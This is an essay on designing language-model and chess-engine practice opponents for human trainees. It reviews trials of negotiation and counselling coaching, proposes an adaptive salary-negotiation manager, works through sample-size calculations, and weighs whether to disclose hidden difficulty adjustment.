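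Shea and colleagues had 374 people negotiate as buyers, first for a used car and then for a summer sublease. After the car negotiation, one group got feedback from the ACE coaching system, another got general advice from GPT-4, and the rest got no feedback. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people comfort a simulated person in trouble, three times each. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors practise with a simulated patient for 20 minutes, with or without feedback, and tested them in a conversation before and after.

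| Trial | Measure | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shea and colleagues | Average price agreed for the sublease (lower is better) | $7,827 | $7,528 with ACE, $7,751 with general advice |
| Kumar and colleagues | People who reliably improved | 2.9% | 21.6% |
| Louie and colleagues | Change in empathy, in standard deviations | −0.52 | +0.23 (not significant) |

The kind of feedback matters too. General advice from GPT-4 did not significantly improve prices. ACE instead checks for eight specific mistakes, some of them by formula. For example, a buyer's new offer should stay below the midpoint between their last offer and either the seller's price or the buyer's own walk-away price, whichever is lower. If a buyer last offered $11,000, the seller wants $14,000 and the buyer's walk-away price is $13,000, the midpoint is $12,000, so ACE would flag an offer of $12,500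 and suggest better wording.

These trials don't show that practice alone is useless. None had a group that did no practice, and people had only a few short conversations in one sitting. Every final test was against a language model, and in two of the trials language models also did the scoring. However, Kumar and colleagues found in a follow-up that independent human raters tended to prefer the conversations that had scored higher.

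The counsellors' results suggest why practice alone can make someone worse. The simulated patients were sceptical of suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer poor ones. But the patients responded much the same whether or not the counsellor had shown empathy, and counsellors who got no feedback gradually showed less of it. Louie and colleagues think people adjust to whatever the patient visibly reacts to. A simulated manager who gives the same answer to well-argued and lazy requests would presumably teach people to put less effort into their arguments.

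One remedy is an opponent whose behaviour depends on how well the trainee performs. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes simulated patients who start guarded and disclose more topics based on a program's scores of the therapist's turns. Twenty practitioners and students tried both these patients and ones who were open from the start. Conversations with the adaptive patients were longer, averaging 14.3 turns against 11.6, but the comparison did not measure how much anyone learned.

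Trainees can rate a kind of review highly and still perform worse after it. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, followed 25 students through five weeks of a psychotherapy course. After each practice session, the software randomly assigned one of four kinds of review. Students rated AI feedback combined with line-by-line reflection as the most useful, at 5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for a general reflection without feedback. Yet they asked significantly fewer good questions in the session that followed it. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying techniques that the software didn't measure. With so few students, the result could also be due to chance.

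The evidence so far on rehearsing pay negotiations is discouraging. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 267 people on Trucey, a coach that gives advice and then plays the other side. Trucey reduced fear more than an ordinary chatbot did, but a written handbook left people feeling more capable than either, and they found it easier to use. In interviews, people said they wanted an overview before specific guidance, but Trucey's turn-by-turn advice gave them the specifics first. The experiment measured how prepared people felt, not what they later earned.

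### Whether "sparring partner" names an objective

People often call such systems sparring partners. Herrmann (2025), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, searched for the phrase and found 650 papers, only 16 of which discussed the idea in any depth. Herrmann defines a sparring partner as an AI that combines cooperation with challenge and competition, at a level that "neither over- nor underchallenges the users". In Herrmann's view, people should feel that they are becoming better than the AI or already are.

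A designer can't optimize this as it stands. The part about level sets upper and lower bounds without units, so the designer has to supply them, for example by keeping the trainee's success rate between 40 and 60 per cent. The part about feeling better can be measured with a questionnaire, but an opponent that gives in easily might well get the top score.

The mix of cooperation and competition looks more promising, because a designer can write it as a reward:

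reward = model's gain + w × trainee's gain

With w at 0 the model only competes, and with w at 1 it gives equal weight to both sides' interests. If the two sides are negotiating only salary, every dollar the trainee gains costs the employer a dollar. At any w below 1 the model, playing the employer, prefers the lowest salary it can get, although a higher w makes it less willing to risk a breakdown in talks. At w = 1 it has no preference among salaries. The value of w matters more when the two sides can trade one thing for another, such as pay for days at home. In both cases, the formula has no term for what the trainee learns.

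Herrmann suggests ending training when the trainee can either predict what the AI will do or answer everything it asks. These criteria are easier to measure, but the first has a familiar weakness, since a pilot who can predict a scripted enemy may have learned only the script.

The definition is still useful as a list of constraints. The simplest way to mix competition and cooperation, as it requires, is to have the model compete during the negotiation and cooperate in the review, as in ACE. Herrmann also considers feedback after the role-play important.

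### A salary negotiation with a moving limit

The following design is untested, and its numbers are invented. The 1,400 player earns $60,000 and is told to negotiate a salary of at least $66,000. The model plays a manager who opens with an offer of $61,000 and has a hidden limit of, say, $70,000.

During the conversation, a second model checks each of the trainee's messages for good moves, such as backing a figure with a reason or asking what constrains the budget. Repeating a move earns no extra credit. After m good moves, up to a maximum of five, ordinary code allows the manager to offer at most

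61,000 + (limit − 61,000) × m/5

| Hidden limit | Highest offer after 2 good moves | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Good moves needed for $66,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $74,000 | $66,200 | $68,800 | $71,400 | $74,000 | 2 |
| $70,000 | $64,600 | $66,400 | $68,200 | $70,000 | 3 |
| $68,000 | $63,800 | $65,200 | $66,600 | $68,000 | 4 |
| $67,000 | $63,400 | $64,600 | $65,800 | $67,000 | 5 |

Lowering the limit therefore makes the same $66,000 harder to get. The control loop works as it does in chess. If the trainee reaches $66,000, the limit falls by $1,000 for the next session, and otherwise it rises by $1,000. The limit settles where the trainee succeeds about half the time. If it rose by $1,500 after a failure instead, the success rate would settle at about 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 1,000 = 0.4 × 1,500. The limit should never fall below $67,000, or the task would soon become impossible.

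Suppose the trainee reliably makes three good moves. At a limit of $70,000 they can get $66,400, so the limit drops to $69,000. The same three moves now get them only $65,800, so the limit goes back up. The limit will keep alternating until the trainee learns a fourth move, which the review should name. They can then succeed at a limit of $68,000 as well.

Several details need care:

- The limit should change only between sessions. In freight brokerage, according to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), people take a withdrawn offer as a sign of bad faith.
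- The same paper describes a common way to shape concessions, which is to raise the fraction to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, the code squares m/5, so two good moves release 16 per cent of the available money instead of 40. This makes the manager hold out for longer.
- The manager must be able to refuse. Chen's results suggest that general permission to lose interest isn't enough, so the code should end the meeting after, say, a second threat.
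- The checking model will make mistakes. ACE's recall, roughly the share of real cases it caught, was only 0.63 for whether an offer came with a reason. A coach should read some transcripts to see which good moves went uncredited.

The trainee may also learn what works on this particular manager. Varying the manager's warmth and dominance between sessions, independently of the budget, would at least stop the trainee from treating a friendly tone as a sign of a large budget.

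## Testing whether the trainee has learned

A trainee who works out what one simulated manager responds to will get a better salary from that manager every week, but may still get nothing from the real meeting. To find out whether the trainee has learned to negotiate, the designer has to test them away from the training opponent.

The test requires far more trainees than most designers can recruit. In chess, detecting a 20-point difference between two kinds of opponent takes about 290 trainees per group. Designers who can't run a trial that large can still check each trainee for a few common faults, such as overconfidence, which opponents that secretly adjust their strength seem to encourage.

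### Why the score against the training opponent misleads

Trainees' scores stay near zero against a full-strength engine and near half against a program that adapts to their level, however much they improve. The difference in scores between a group trained against one and a group trained against the other doesn't show which group learned more, because it comes from the designer's choice of opponent.

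A trainee's score against an adaptive opponent partly measures the method used to adjust the difficulty. In *Continuous Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in a Visual Working Memory Game* (2023), the same 52 people played a memory game under three such methods, with 20 rounds of each in random order, and their win rates differed between the methods.

Hidden help can also look like skill. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, had 120 people shoot zombie toys for what appeared to be 90 seconds. For half of them, the clock ran slower when they were doing badly and faster when they were doing well. That half averaged 406 points, against 346 for the others. They had no more practice, so the extra 60 points came from the clock. Robb and Zhang (2022) also found that people performed better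 in a game that adapted to them than in versions with constant or steadily rising difficulty, which may also reflect help rather than skill.

An opponent with fixed settings avoids this problem, but a trainee can learn its habits, as pilots do with scripted enemies. An adaptive program's strength setting is a better record of the trainee's progress than its win rate, but the setting can rise just because the trainee has found an opening that the program always mishandles.

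### A trial in five steps

1. Before training starts, choose the measure and write down how to analyse it. For chess, this could be the score in 50 games against programs with fixed settings and known ratings, at the speed the trainees play at their club.
2. Give every trainee this test before they train.
3. Assign the trainees at random to at least two kinds of opponent, with the same number of games and the same reviews.
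4. After training, test everyone against opponents that neither group has met.
5. Repeat the test about a month later, with no practice against the program in between, and treat this result as the main one.

Researchers have to choose the measure in advance because the more measures they compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If two opponents teach equally well and a trial compares them on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

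Players' existing ratings are a poor measure of learning. Each chess site and each speed of play has its own scale, so *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) had to standardize the ratings of its 20 players before comparing them. Ratings also show only how players stand relative to each other. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examines tournament chess after much stronger engines became freely available in autumn 2020. Draws, which were already more common among stronger players, became more frequent, but the rankings hardly changed. Testing players against programs with fixed settings would show an improvement that everyone shares.

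The starting test also gives a fair way to decide whose results to count. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistants rather than opponents, but ran into a problem that a trial of opponents would share. In its first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that could supply the answers, and then did three more without help. People who had used the assistant did better during practice but solved 57 per cent of the final problems, against 74 per cent for the rest.

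However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. The assistant helped weak participants meet this threshold, so the combined exclusions removed only 6 of the 191 people in its group but 43 of the 163 in the unaided group, which therefore lost many of its weakest members. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, which removed about 12 per cent of each group. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but was still significant.

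Dropout could cause the same bias in a chess trial. If trainees who find the win-maximizing engine too discouraging quit, only the keenest will remain, and the engine will seem to teach better than it does. The designer should invite everyone to the final tests, including people who stopped training, and compare the groups as originally assigned.

Tests after training need opponents of known strength, because a change in score could otherwise reflect a harder or easier test. Wang et al. (2026), in *More than a Judge*, trained software testers with an AI program's feedback and then had them test an unfamiliar application. The testers' reports became clearer and more adequate, but their other skills did not improve as evenly. The researchers thought this might be partly because the testers had to adjust to the new application. A designer of chess opponents can reduce the problem by drawing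 each test's opponents at random from a pool that nobody trains against.

Some of the test games should be against people, because practice with machines may leave players worse at punishing human blunders. The tests should come a month after practice, because performance straight after practice can be a poor guide to learning. Liu and colleagues gave their final problems within minutes of practice, so their result doesn't show how long the harm lasts.

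### How many trainees the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

n is the number of trainees in each group, δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the trainees' measured gains. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With these values, n is about 15.7 × σ² / δ².

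Trainees who practice against an adaptive opponent would plausibly differ from those who practice against a win-maximizing one by 10 to 30 Elo points. Gaessler and Piezunka estimate that even access to chess computers, compared with none, raised players' ratings by only about 11 points.

The spread σ has two sources. People improve by different amounts, and this example assumes a standard deviation of 50 points for their true gains. That is a guess, which a pilot trial should replace. The test also adds noise. The result of one even game without draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and near an even score, one Elo point changes the expected score by 0.00144. A single game therefore measures strength with an error of 0.5 / 0.00144, or about 347 Elo points, and 50 games have an error of 347 / √50, or 49 points. A gain is the difference between two tests, so the test error counts twice:

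σ² = 50² + 2 × 49² ≈ 7,300

This makes σ about 85 points. To detect a 20-point difference, each group needs 15.7 × 7,300 / 400, or about 290 trainees.

| Games in each test | Trainees per group for a 10-point difference | For 20 points | For 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,280 | 570 | 250 |
| 50 | 1,150 | 290 | 130 |
| 100 | 770 | 190 | 90 |
| Unlimited (no test error) | 390 | 100 | 40 |

Longer tests reduce the number of trainees needed but increase the total number of games. With one test before training and one after, 50-game tests require 290 trainees per group and 58,000 games in total, while 100-game tests require 190 trainees per group and 76,000 games. A large chess site could organize either, but a club could not. The delayed test adds 50% more games. If a fifth of the trainees drop out, the designer has to recruit about 360 per group to finish with 290.

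Subtracting the starting score from the final one carries all of the starting score's error into the result. The designer can instead use the starting score to predict the final one and compare how far each group ends up from the prediction. If trainees' true starting strengths also have a standard deviation of 50 points and don't affect how much they gain, this reduces 290 to about 240.

Small trials can detect only very large differences. With 20 trainees per group and 50 games per test, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 75 points. Adding games helps little when a trial has very few people, and even a long series leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *RuleSmith* (2026), three of the researchers played 60 games of a strategy game against each of two AI opponents, in random order and without knowing which they were facing. They won 80 per cent of the games against the stronger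 one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 88 per cent. That interval corresponds to an advantage of about 130 to 350 Elo points for the players.

### Hidden adjustment and overconfidence

Constant and Levieux (2019), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*, tested how adaptive difficulty affects players' view of their own ability. They built three games, one each for logic, movement and perception, in which players bet on their chances of success. Players are overconfident if their bets imply a higher chance of winning than they have, for example 70 per cent for someone who wins half the time. The games either chose the difficulty at random or adapted it to the player. Constant and Levieux found that adaptation could make players highly overconfident.

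They suggest that this boost may partly explain why adaptive games are enjoyable. A game company might welcome that, but the 1,400 player could enter tournaments in too strong a section or skip reviews they think they no longer need.

One likely cause is that people judge their skill by how often they succeed, and the program controls how often that happens. In the shooting game in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026), players who hit more of their targets were also more confident (correlation 0.43). But confidence also rose with the difficulty level players reached, from 3.2 out of 7 at the lowest level to 4.9 at the highest. The paper attributes this to better players reaching higher levels, so confidence was still partly related to skill despite the adaptation.

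People also misjudge difficulty when nothing adapts to them. Constant, Levieux and colleagues (2017), in *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games*, found that players strongly underestimated high levels of difficulty. A trainee's overconfidence therefore doesn't prove that the opponent caused it, which is why Constant and Levieux's comparison with random difficulty matters. Lusty (2026), a student dissertation and so weaker evidence, compared a platform game with no help, hidden help and visible help, and found that hidden help always improved players' opinion of their own skill.

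A designer can measure overconfidence by asking trainees to predict their score before each test. Suppose a player rated 1,400 expects to score 60 per cent against opponents with the same rating, but scores 45 per cent. By the Elo formula, the prediction corresponds to a rating of about 1,470 and the result to about 1,365. A 50-game test measures strength only to within about 50 points, so one such gap may be due to chance, but three in a row probably aren't.

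### Whether to tell trainees that the opponent is holding back

Designers have reasonable arguments for keeping the adjustment secret. Trainees who know about it can exploit it, for example by losing on purpose. In Denisova and Cairns's experiment, some players who knew exactly how the clock worked tried to use it to get more time. Knowing about the adjustment can also make a win less satisfying. In *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, 22.6 per cent of achievement-minded players who learned of the adjustment after playing felt that it diminished their achievement.

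That result is also a reason to tell trainees about the adjustment at the start, since those players found out afterwards. Murphy and Bourazeri, in *Transparent and Adaptive Gaming*, argue that unexplained adjustment can frustrate players and seem unfair. For a training opponent, the strongest reason for telling them is that trainees need an accurate idea of their own strength, which they can't get from wins the program has secretly made easier.

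In the most useful comparison, Denisova and Cairns varied what players knew about the clock separately from whether it adapted. A third of the players were told nothing, a third were told that the clock adjusted to their performance, and a third were also told how. Players given the full explanation felt significantly more immersed than those told nothing. The adaptation itself increased immersion by about the same amount whatever players knew. A second experiment, in which 60 people played a different game for 20 minutes, produced the same pattern.

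Other comparisons found little harm in telling players about the adjustment. In the Aalto thesis, players who knew about it beforehand found the game 15 per cent more challenging than those who didn't. In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025), nine players, some with upper-limb disabilities, competed in a shooting game with and without automatic aiming help, and with and without disclosure of that help. Disclosure did not notably change the players' ratings, and seven of the nine thought that players should be told. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, less skilled players still thought this kind of balancing was good for group play after learning that they had received help.

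None of these experiments measured learning, and all the help was fairly subtle. A chess program that ignores an undefended queen is much more obvious, and a trainee may resent it more. Still, telling people seems to do little harm, so a designer should explain before the first game that the program adjusts its strength, and show its current level. The program can list its concessions in the review, but it shouldn't point them out during the game, because the trainee would then know that a better move was available.

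The wording used to describe an opponent needs care, particularly in a trial. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both bidders paid but only the higher bidder won. They told participants only true things about their opponents, but varied how much they said. Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, whatever the opponent actually was. Telling them that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points, while describing it only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

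In a chess trial, telling one group that it faces a full-strength engine could change how that group plays, whichever engine it actually faces. The designer can instead tell everyone that they will play "a computer program", which is true for both groups. To study disclosure as well, the designer could give half of each group an exact description of their opponent. Each comparison would still use all the trainees, provided the description has about the same effect in both groups.

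### Signs of trouble in a single trainee

Most designers will never run a trial with hundreds of people, but they can watch their own trainees for signs of trouble. Results alone are not enough, because a trainee may lose interest before their play gets worse. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had lost access to the assistant skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, against 11 per cent for the others. In the second experiment the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In chess, early resignations and skipped reviews are similar signs of reduced effort.

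A trainee who is losing interest may benefit from a few hard games mixed into an easier month. *Difficulty Pacing Impact on Player Motivation* (2022) compared four patterns of difficulty in a shooting game played by 67 students at a video game school. Patterns with peaks affected motivation more than flat ones did. The result may not apply here, because the students played a different kind of game and may be keener than most trainees.

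The remedies below are reasonable first attempts, and no trial has compared them with the alternatives.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee has learned one program's habits | Over 50 games against each, the trainee scores at least 20 percentage points more against the training program than against an unfamiliar one with the same rating | Rotate several programs with different styles, and vary their openings |
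| The trainee has stopped improving | Three monthly tests against fixed programs show no gain | Lower the target score from 50 to 40 per cent, and work on one fault from the reviews |
| The trainee has become overconfident | Predicted scores are higher than actual scores in three tests running | Show the opponent's level after every game, and compare each prediction with the result |
| The trainee is giving up | The trainee plays fewer games each week, resigns early or stops reviewing losses | Offer an easier opponent after three straight losses, let the trainee choose some opponents, and keep a few hard games |
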